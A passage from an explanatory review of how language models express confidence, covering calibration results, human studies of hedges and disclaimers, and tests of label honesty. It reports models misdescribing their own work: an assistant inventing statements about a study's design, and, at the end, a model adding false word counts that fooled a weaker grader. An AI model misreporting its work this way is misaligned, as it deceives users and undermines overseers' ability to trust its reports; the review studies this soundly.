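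Results for newer models depend heavily on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models answer questions from a folder of invented financial documents. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could work out which kind of person had written each of several anonymous answers. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested them on changes in land over four decades of satellite images, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested them on naming the author of a text. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to solve each problem on a list of open mathematical problems in geometric analysis, then had it try.

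| Model | Task | Average label | Share right | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open problems | 61.7% | 10.3% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Financial documents, with only the relevant ones in the folder | 98.5% | 82.9% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Matching answers to writers | 64% | 63% | *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* |
| GPT-6 Sol | Satellite records, questions that need no map | 88% | 93.9% | *EarthRecord* |
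| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same satellite questions | 71% | 94.2% | *EarthRecord* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Same satellite questions | 94% | 91.8% | *EarthRecord* |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Naming a text's author | 43% | 5% | *Frontier models need only one text* |

GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated when matching answers to writers, but about 16 points overconfident with the financial documents. Calling a model "well calibrated" therefore means little without naming the task. Sánchez's 16-point figure is probably too high, because his automatic grader marked some right answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". Under the same grader, Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. Its labels of 90% or more averaged 94.5%, and 94.8% of those answers were right. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, these labels averaged 93.5%, and 88.9% of the answers were right.

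The mathematical problems produced the largest gap. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's labels implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by labelling everything 50%. Its AUROC was still 71%. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70, so a mathematician could have used the labels to decide which problems to try first. The design probably made the overconfidence look worse, because the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher. A list chosen this way tends to over-represent problems whose difficulty the model underestimated.

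Claude models often give labels that are too low. On the satellite questions, including those that need a map, Opus 5.5 gave a label of 90% or more in only 1.9% of its runs, and was right in all of them. GPT-6 Sol gave a label that high in 41.3% of its runs and was right in 96.4% of those. Gemini 3 Flash gave one in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. Someone who accepted only answers labelled 90% or more would get very few answers from Opus and many errors from Gemini, so the threshold has to suit the model.

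In *Frontier models need only one text*, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 also understated their confidence. They named the wrong person with a confidence label of 80% or more in 0.3% and 0.4% of their answers, respectively, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Some developers have made progress. In a test of matching answers to writers, GPT-4o was overconfident by 60 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about two years newer, was overconfident by one. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick's labels averaged 87.5%, but it got only 58.3% right. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average label within a fraction of a point of its accuracy. But newer models aren't always better. DeepSeek V4 was among the most confident models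 at matching answers to writers, and had the lowest accuracy when it got no information about the setting.

Models also misjudge their own work on longer tasks. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 points, whereas the newer Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted before starting a computer task whether they would complete it. All were overconfident. On one set of tasks, their overconfidence ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

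Models still have large calibration errors on the hardest questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a leaderboard for 2,500 expert-level questions. When it began, models typically got less than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80 points. The top entry now gets 54.8% right with an error of 39, and the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. Scale Labs squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. (The 200 claims above would have an error of 12.7 points on this measure instead of 9.5.) Reviewers also considered only questions that had already stumped several models, so a model is especially likely to get them wrong without any sign of it.

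### High confidence in invented answers

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* reports that models gave their highest confidence to fabrications, a far worse result for self-reported confidence than Meyer's. The AUROC was between 28% and 36%, which means a wrong answer usually had a higher confidence label than a right one.

Much of the difference comes from the questions. Meyer and colleagues used trivia questions with real answers. The other study mixed ordinary facts with surprising ones, such as that wombats produce cube-shaped droppings, and with questions about things that don't exist. Confidence was highest on plausible inventions, like a syndrome with a made-up name or a conference talk that never took place. If a model's label mainly follows how plausible an answer sounds, it will do well on trivia, where plausible answers are usually right, but badly on a test that mixes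 strange truths with plausible inventions.

The models differed too. The study of fabrications used OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral, while Meyer and colleagues used DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Nobody gave both sets of questions to the same models, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the models. In *ConfidenceBench*, the best models often gave 25%, the label for a pure guess, when asked about things like the kiosk in Madrid, which hints that better models can recognise some of their limits. But the kiosk question describes a real street corner and contains nothing false for a model to accept. Meyer's figures are also imprecise because the two models made only 17 errors in total.

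In the study of fabrications, using token probabilities worked better than asking the model for its confidence. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens had an AUROC of 76%. But the measure failed on citations, because the models' probabilities were less spread out for invented citations than for real ones.

So for the school post, a parent can put more trust in the label on an answer to "Do teenagers sleep more when school starts later?" than on an answer to "What did Professor Marsh's 2019 study of school starting times find?" If that study doesn't exist, the model may still describe it and label the description 95%. The parent should confirm that the study exists before asking what it found.

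### From quiz answers to essays

Confidence labels are harder to score in an essay than on a quiz question, which has one short answer and usually an answer key. To score an essay's labels, someone has to divide the text into claims, get a label for each, check the claims without seeing the labels, and then compare the labels with the results.

Dividing the text into claims takes judgement. "Later starts give pupils more sleep, so marks would rise within two years" contains a claim about sleep, a forecast about marks and a claim that one causes the other. The division also affects the score. A model that adds fifty obvious claims, such as that pupils attend school on weekdays, and labels them all 99% will improve (lower) its average Brier score without providing any more useful information about marks.

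Meyer and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence label for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with the subjects' Wikipedia articles without seeing the labels. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers checked these by hand and found that 15 of the verdicts were wrong. After corrections, 83 claims were supported, five were contradicted and 12 couldn't be settled from the articles. The labels averaged 92% on the supported claims and 83% on the contradicted ones, but a reader who saw "83%" would still expect the claim to be true.

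The 12 unsettled claims could reverse the conclusion about calibration. Among the other 88, the average label was about 91% and 94% of the claims were supported, so the model looks slightly underconfident. If all 12 were false and had similar labels, only 83% of all 100 claims would be true, and the model would be overconfident. Unsettled claims may well be the ones for which readers most need a label, so anyone who publishes a score for an essay should say how many claims were left out.

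These were simple biographical facts, which are much easier to check than most of what people argue about in essays. A post may also call a policy fair, or predict something that will happen only if the school changes its hours. An essay can mislead even when all its claims are true, for example by leaving out the problem with the buses, and labels on the claims it does make won't reveal the omission.

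A label on the whole text doesn't solve this, because the same text can contain both accurate and false claims. While preparing his paper with help from Fable 5, Sánchez received replies that combined accurate tables of results with invented statements about how he had designed the study, all in the same tone. When he challenged the model, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but an average label for those replies would have been too low for the tables and too high for the invented statements.

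Researchers have begun to adapt the sampling method to longer texts by grouping passages that mean the same thing, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider scoring open-ended text an unsolved problem. For now, developers can test labels on the parts of an essay that someone can check, such as dates, quantities and what a cited study found. A forecast needs a date and a measure before anyone can score it. "60% likely that average exam marks will be higher two years after the change" has both, but it can be scored only if the school makes the change.

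## Whether readers make better use of AI answers that state their confidence

Even accurate confidence labels may not help readers, who may ignore or misinterpret them. Researchers usually test this by giving people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and recording which ones they accept. A label helps if people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, or fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. If they accept fewer of both, the label has only made them more cautious.

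Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right and 25 are wrong.

| Readers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| See no label | 80% (60 answers) | 80% (20 answers) | 25% |
| See a label and grow warier of everything | 60% (45 answers) | 60% (15 answers) | 25% |
| See a label and grow warier of wrong answers | 80% (60 answers) | 40% (10 answers) | 14% |

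The second group avoids five mistakes but loses 15 good answers. These readers could have done equally well without a label by randomly rejecting a quarter of the answers they were about to accept. Rejecting more answers may still be worthwhile if mistakes are very harmful or the AI is usually wrong. The third group avoids ten mistakes and loses no good answers.

### Hedges in the right places

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, applied this kind of test to recordings of a puzzle game. A person sees a target pattern and describes its pieces one at a time to an AI. The AI chooses from 24 pieces, many of which look alike, and the person can't see its choices. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI may place the wrong one and still report that it has placed the pink spiral. In the recordings, the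 AI's messages often just repeated the person's description.

The researchers showed these recordings to 210 adults in Britain, who each saw one of five versions of the game and played the person's role. For each move, participants estimated how likely it was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI chose the right piece in only 36% of the moves.

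| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Original message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| The same, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
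| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Precise descriptions made people considerably better at telling them apart, even though the AI sounded no less confident. Someone who asked for a clockwise spiral and reads that the AI placed a counter-clockwise one can spot the mistake without a hedge.

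Adding hedges to the wrong moves reduced their acceptance by another 21 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. People then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board. The researchers hedged only about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which required knowing which moves were wrong. No real system has this information, and one that did could choose a different piece.

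### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

The researchers also tried a method that a real system could use. In a separate request, they asked the model, GPT-4.1, how likely each of the 24 pieces was to be the intended one. When the model spread its probability widely enough across the pieces, they added a hedge to the move.

Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves nearly as often. The hedges also made people less likely to accept right moves. Participants who saw only the descriptions accepted 87% of the 13 right moves among the 42, while those who also saw the hedges accepted 49%. In 100 moves like these, adding the hedges to the descriptions would prevent about four mistakes and lose about seven right moves.

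Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. But the differences between these two groups weren't statistically significant, so it is safer to say that the hedges didn't help.

The main problem was poor discrimination between right and wrong moves, rather than poor calibration. In a larger set of 554 moves, 53% were right, and when asked, the model gave its chosen pieces an average probability of 55%. These stated probabilities had a calibration error of 15 percentage points. Token probabilities averaged 97% and were far worse calibrated, with an error of 44 points. But both methods discriminated about equally poorly, with an AUROC of 65% for stated probabilities and 64% for token probabilities. In the early games from which the researchers drew the participants' moves, the stated probabilities had an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing.

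The researchers found one reason for the weak signal by altering the games and testing GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Vaguer instructions raised the models' stated uncertainty, as they should. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed stated uncertainty, because the models tended to pick a single look-alike. Questions about which piece the person meant were also rare, following 3.5% of instructions with GPT-4.1, 6.2% with GPT-5.5 and 16.7% with GPT-5.

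The participants judged recorded moves, and their choices had no effect on the game. In live play they might have learned from mistakes, or grown tired of checking. A puzzle piece is also much easier to describe exactly than a claim about exam marks.

### Hedges that make people check

An earlier experiment suggests that hedges can help even when they don't indicate which answers are wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the internet, and most participants also saw answers attributed to an AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", on a random half of the answers. Another saw impersonal hedges, such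 as "There is uncertainty, but it seems..."

Participants with no AI got 74.2% of the questions right. Those who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9%. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%, and impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The original paper reports that the improvement from first-person hedges was statistically significant, although Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that hedging didn't improve accuracy.

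Kim and colleagues also separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Because every question had two possible answers, their figures show how often people's final answers matched the AI's.

| Answers | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI shown (matches by coincidence) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI without any hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
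| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Because the hedges were random, following them alone could not have produced this difference. They probably prompted people to look elsewhere, and a search tends to confirm right answers and expose wrong ones. In the first-person group, 34% reported using their own internet search on hedged answers, compared with 23% on the others.

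People who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer wrong answers even when there was no hedge, so the hedges may also have made them more careful in general. Their overall accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged answers. The benefit probably depended on the AI being wrong half the time, and they still did no better than people who had no AI. With a more accurate AI, random hedges would mostly lead people to check answers that were right.

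First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, lowering their average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the wording that works best. Microsoft, where most of the researchers worked, includes first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

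That warning seems justified. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more detailed labels on 192 people, using a similar set of medical questions. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the AI's argument with a score for each step, and a third saw red highlighting on individual words that the model had been less sure of. A fourth group saw no labels. Every group saw answers with the same content, and half of the answers were wrong.

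The highlighting made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram didn't, but people who saw it did less checking of their own, such as searching the internet or opening the links provided. None of the labels reliably improved accuracy. People may have studied the diagram instead of the sources, whereas Kim's short hedges gave them nothing else to study. The experiment can't show that detail itself reduced checking, because the three displays also looked different and used different methods to estimate uncertainty. It does suggest that anyone who labels each claim in an AI report should find out whether readers still open the sources.

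### Doubting an answer without knowing a better one

Readers without labels have to judge an answer by how it sounds, and they aren't good at it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 75–78%. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 59–60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

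Longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling which were right. This is a problem for AI essays, because an AI can easily write several fluent paragraphs in support of a weak claim.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their real confidence. People's confidence closely followed the wording. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the models' token probabilities, to estimate what would happen if it always did. They estimated that people would become better calibrated and better at recognising wrong answers.

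Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions would not improve, though. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the AI, and chose its answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. A reader who correctly doubts option A still has to choose between B, C and D. Poelitz and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people followed an AI's confidence scores but made no better decisions because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

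Kim's participants could search for a better answer, and the puzzle game's players knew which piece they had asked for. A school governor who reads that higher exam marks are "60% likely" has neither advantage unless the post links to the study. The label can still help the governor decide how much to spend on the change, or whether to wait for better evidence.

### What "I'm not sure" means to readers

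The wording of an AI answer strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with a given phrase. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 answers per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The gap between the first and last phrases is far too large for that.

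In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou tested whether expressions of confidence affect readers the same way in different languages. The participants were bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. They read hard geography questions and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Those who spoke Japanese and English relied more on hedged replies in Japanese. Hedges are so routine in Japanese that a phrase like "I think" probably conveys less doubt than it does in English.

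People also relied on confident phrases more often in Japanese, 79% of the time, compared with 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. GPT-4o's confident answers to a separate set of exam questions were wrong 15% of the time in Japanese and 11% in English. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a confident answer is wrong and a reader relies on it, which was 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English.

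Participants never saw the answers themselves, so the experiment measured how people react to phrases, not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on confidently worded ones. A chatbot that doesn't state its confidence therefore still influences how much readers rely on it. Percentages might keep their meaning in translation better than hedges do, but the experiment didn't include any.

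### Learning how good the labels are

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour and never revealed which answers were right. People who use the same chatbot every day might learn how far to believe its labels. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common, and its confidence in that guess. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately found out. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

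The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its stated confidence was accurate in one group, too high in another, too low in a third and reversed in the fourth. In the reversed group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
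| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfident and underconfident labels, and by the end they did as well with these labels as with calibrated ones. Reversed labels were much harder, and 44% of the people given them never really learned to use them. This matters because *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* reports that some models give their highest confidence to fabricated answers. Readers are likely to take high confidence as a sign that an answer is correct, and many may keep doing so for some time after the evidence shows that it isn't.

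The task was unusually favourable to learning because the AI's confidence separated right guesses from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of them accurately. Readers who know that a chatbot is overconfident can turn its "90%" into "75%". They can't correct labels like those in the puzzle game, which were about equally common on right and wrong moves. If regular users get feedback, developers may therefore help them more by improving how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than by perfecting its calibration.

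People need feedback to learn whether to trust an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of an AI's track record, not of confidence labels. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Without their knowledge, the AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations in some groups, and for the wrong answer in all four in others. In the fifth, it could argue for either answer, whatever its record. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time in the fifth conversation and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

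Programmers often get quick feedback, because wrong code tends to fail, but readers of essays seldom do. A governor who acts on a forecast about exam marks must wait two years for the results, and even then won't know what would have happened without the change. Jones and colleagues also found that people began by trusting the AI and lost trust only when they saw it make mistakes. Readers who never see the mistakes may keep their initial trust indefinitely. They would have to rely on a published test of the model's labels instead of experience.

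### Notices that never change

Many AI products carry a standing disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", with every answer. Readers can't use it to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it could still help by prompting them to check, as Kim's random hedges did. However, those hedges were much harder to overlook than small print under every reply, because they replaced the first word of the answer and appeared only half the time.

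The evidence on whether disclaimers reduce trust is mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. In *The Transparency Trap: How AI Disclaimers Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions*, Todkar (2026) argues that disclaimers can have the opposite effect, but the paper's evidence is much weaker than its subtitle implies.

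Todkar asked 52 people, most of them highly educated, to rate short passages about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was highest for bold type, at 3.40, but placement made no statistically significant difference. Even passages without a disclaimer averaged 3.12, which suggests that people were partly guessing.

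The claim about overconfidence rests largely on written comments, such as one from a participant who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. That reaction is plausible, since Sah, Malaviya and Thompson found that readers trusted bloggers more after a disclosure. But a few comments can't show how common it is, and nobody in the study made a high-stakes decision. Todkar also suggests that people had learned to ignore banners, because passages about AI with a banner scored 3.11, only 0.01 below those with no disclaimer. Each participant saw about ten passages, which is far too few to show how people respond after seeing the same warning many times.

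A good test of disclaimers would record what people do as well as what they think. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI errors, separates scepticism, verification and reliance, which don't always change together. In Villavicencio's experiment, for example, the diagram reduced checking without increasing agreement. People who see a disclaimer could likewise report more scepticism in a survey but still copy answers without checking them.

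Developers could replace some disclaimers with information about the particular answer. In the puzzle game, a precise description of the chosen piece expressed no doubt but still reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points. For an answer about exam marks, the equivalent might be a process claim such as "This comes from the abstract of one foreign study."

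## Checking an AI's label for honesty

A process claim such as "This comes from the abstract of one foreign study" helps readers only if it is true. Suppose a language model labels its report on school starting times "About 80% confident that a nine o'clock start would raise marks. 14 sources read in full." A school governor could ask whether claims that this model labels 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. They could also ask whether the model is itself about 80% confident or just picked a number that sounded plausible, and whether it really read 14 sources in full.

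These questions need separate tests, of accuracy, sincerity and process. A label can pass two of them and fail the third.

| What the model did | Accurate? | Sincere? | Process claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 14 sources, misread them the same way every time, and labelled its false conclusions 95% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read all 14 sources and labelled every claim 60%. Of the claims, 60% were true, but it had no doubt about some and was guessing at others | Yes | No | Yes |
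| Gave labels that matched both the results and its own confidence, but opened only three of the sources | Yes | Yes | No |

"Accurate" in this table means calibrated.

### Scoring labels against the truth

An accuracy test requires no knowledge of how the model works. The checker has the model label its claims, finds out which ones are true, and grades the labels with the Brier score or a similar measure, as in the earlier example of 200 claims.

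Even labels that pass a check for honesty may not be enough to filter out the errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 71%, near the bottom of the range they found in published tests on factual questions. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its right answers. This loss became negligible only with an AUROC of 95% or more. They therefore prefer that models give doubtful answers with an honest hedge.

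An accuracy test can't show where a label came from. If a company's software corrected every "90%" to "72%", readers would get a better number, but that number would no longer be the model's own. The test also can't verify any single label.

### Comparing hedges with repeated answers

Nobody can observe a model's confidence directly, so a test of sincerity needs a proxy. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Gal Yona and two colleagues proposed using agreement across repeated answers. They argued that a model equally likely to give two contradictory answers shouldn't state either one without hedging.

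Suppose a parent asks a model when the town's school opened. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers, "The school opened in 1911."
2. A second model estimates how likely a reader would think this is, judging only by the wording. A flat statement might score 0.95.
3. The researchers ask the same question 20 more times and count the contradictions. If 12 answers give another year, the model's confidence is 1 − 12/20 = 0.40. (An answer like "the early 1910s" doesn't count as a contradiction.)
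4. They subtract the gap between the two figures from 1. Here the score is 1 − (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.45.

If the model had written "It may have been 1911", and readers took that to mean about a 40% chance, it would have scored 1. The score doesn't depend on the real date, so the flat statement counts as insincere even if the school did open in 1911.

A simple average of these scores would favour models that usually have high confidence. A model that never hedges, and whose answers agree 90% of the time, would average about 0.9. The researchers therefore grouped the answers into ten bands by confidence and weighted the bands equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5.

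The study's five GPT and Gemini models scored 0.52–0.57 when simply asked to answer, because none of them hedged. When the models were asked to hedge, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of two sets of questions. The hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) measured confidence differently and had GPT-4o explain its verdicts on political statements. It also found only a weak relationship between how assertive GPT-4o sounded and how certain it was.

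*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2024 test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Simply asking a model to hedge improved sincerity a little, while prompts that told it to reflect on its own confidence improved sincerity by up to 61%. Existing methods of making labels more accurate mostly didn't improve sincerity, and some reduced it.

That last result makes sense if, for example, a model has learned a popular mistake and repeats it in all 20 extra answers. Training for accuracy might lower its label from 95% to 40%, which is closer to the truth but further from the model's confidence as this test measures it. A governor deciding what to do should prefer the 40%. Sincerity matters more for claims that nobody can check, because no record of accuracy is available for them.

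A model might also use "probably" consistently but with a different meaning than people give it. Readers could then learn that meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences where it appeared, then checked whether that average held for new questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's hedges were off by 0.11 on questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on other kinds. All 13 models did worse when the kind of question changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hedges were the most stable, at 0.08 and 0.12, but probably in part because its confidence was much the same whichever hedge it used. A reader who learns how a model uses "probably" in history therefore can't assume that the word has the same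 meaning in medicine.

### What repeated answers can't establish

Agreement across answers is a reasonable stand-in for confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that it was the most robust of the signals tested. But a model that always gives the same answer may just have a fixed habit, and the method can't distinguish this from a well-founded belief.

Judging the wording is another weak point. When Liu and colleagues compared the 2024 method's wording scores with people's ratings of the same hedges, the correlation was only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They raised it to 0.67 with new instructions and a different judging model. A low sincerity score may therefore be partly due to errors in judging the wording.

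A model can also learn to sound sincere without matching its hedges to its uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training a model on answers with hedges that match how often its own answers agree with each other. Yona and colleagues warn that a model trained to hedge might learn only a rule of thumb, such as "hedge whenever the question mentions someone obscure". This would often produce the right hedge, since models have learned less about obscure people. A checker could expose the rule by asking about obscure people the model has learned a lot about. Yona and colleagues also point out that the training examples go out of date. If the model later learns a fact, an example that hedges that fact trains it to be insincere.

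### What tests of internal states add

A stronger test would examine the confidence itself and show that it affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They had four models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions again, adding an option not to answer.

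GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which ones it would decline far better than question difficulty did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test whether confidence caused this behaviour, the researchers changed the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident with its activity on 25 where it wasn't. They then added the difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while it worked on 500 new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the new questions with the strongest push towards doubt and 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

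The models also rated their confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The models' internal activity contained more information than either measure. So a model has a kind of confidence that its label can match, and its stated confidence partly reflects it.

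These experiments don't show that an "80%" label above a particular essay is sincere. They used four-option questions with one-word answers, and the researchers could alter only Gemma because altering a model requires access to its internal workings. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it hardly ever declined to answer.

However, anyone can use the second step. A checker could turn the report's claims into questions for the model, tell it that a wrong answer is worse than none, and allow it to decline. If the model declines to answer a question about a claim it labelled 95%, the checker has reason to doubt the label.

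### Fourteen sources and a log

Process claims are often the easiest part of a label to check. When a model opens a document, the software that fetches it can record the address, the time and which pages the model received. Suppose the log for the school report lists 14 documents, and the model received only the first page of 11 of them and more of the other three.

The label was "14 sources read in full". A checker could test it as follows:

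1. Decide what the words mean. "Source" might mean a distinct document, so that two copies of one paper count once. "Read in full" has to mean at least that every page reached the model.
2. Get the log from whoever runs the software. The model's own summary of what it did is only another process claim.
3. Compare the pages delivered with the length of each document. A press release may be only one page long. A 30-page study that the model left at page four doesn't count, even though the model read past the first page.
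4. Find out which sources support the claims that matter.

Suppose all 14 documents are long and the model received only one in full. An honest label would be: "14 sources opened, three read past the first page, one read in full. The figure on marks comes from a first page." The label's last sentence may be the most useful, because a paper's first page usually contains little more than the abstract.

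The log can show that the model didn't read something, but not that it took in what it received. The model may have received all 30 pages of a study and ignored the warning on page 20. The checker can look in the report for details that appear only on the study's later pages. Such details are good evidence that the model read those pages, though their absence proves little.

Other claims about process leave less evidence. If an AI writes "I double-checked the figures", the log should contain a second search or calculation. If it writes "I found no British studies", the log should contain a list of searches, which someone can repeat or improve on. If it writes "I weighed the arguments for eight o'clock", there may be no record to check.

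### When models misdescribe their work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) includes a clear case of a false label. A user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to guarantee and that it should approximate. It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, although they weren't those lengths. The answers were graded by a weaker model that was bad at counting, and the false numbers helped mislead it.

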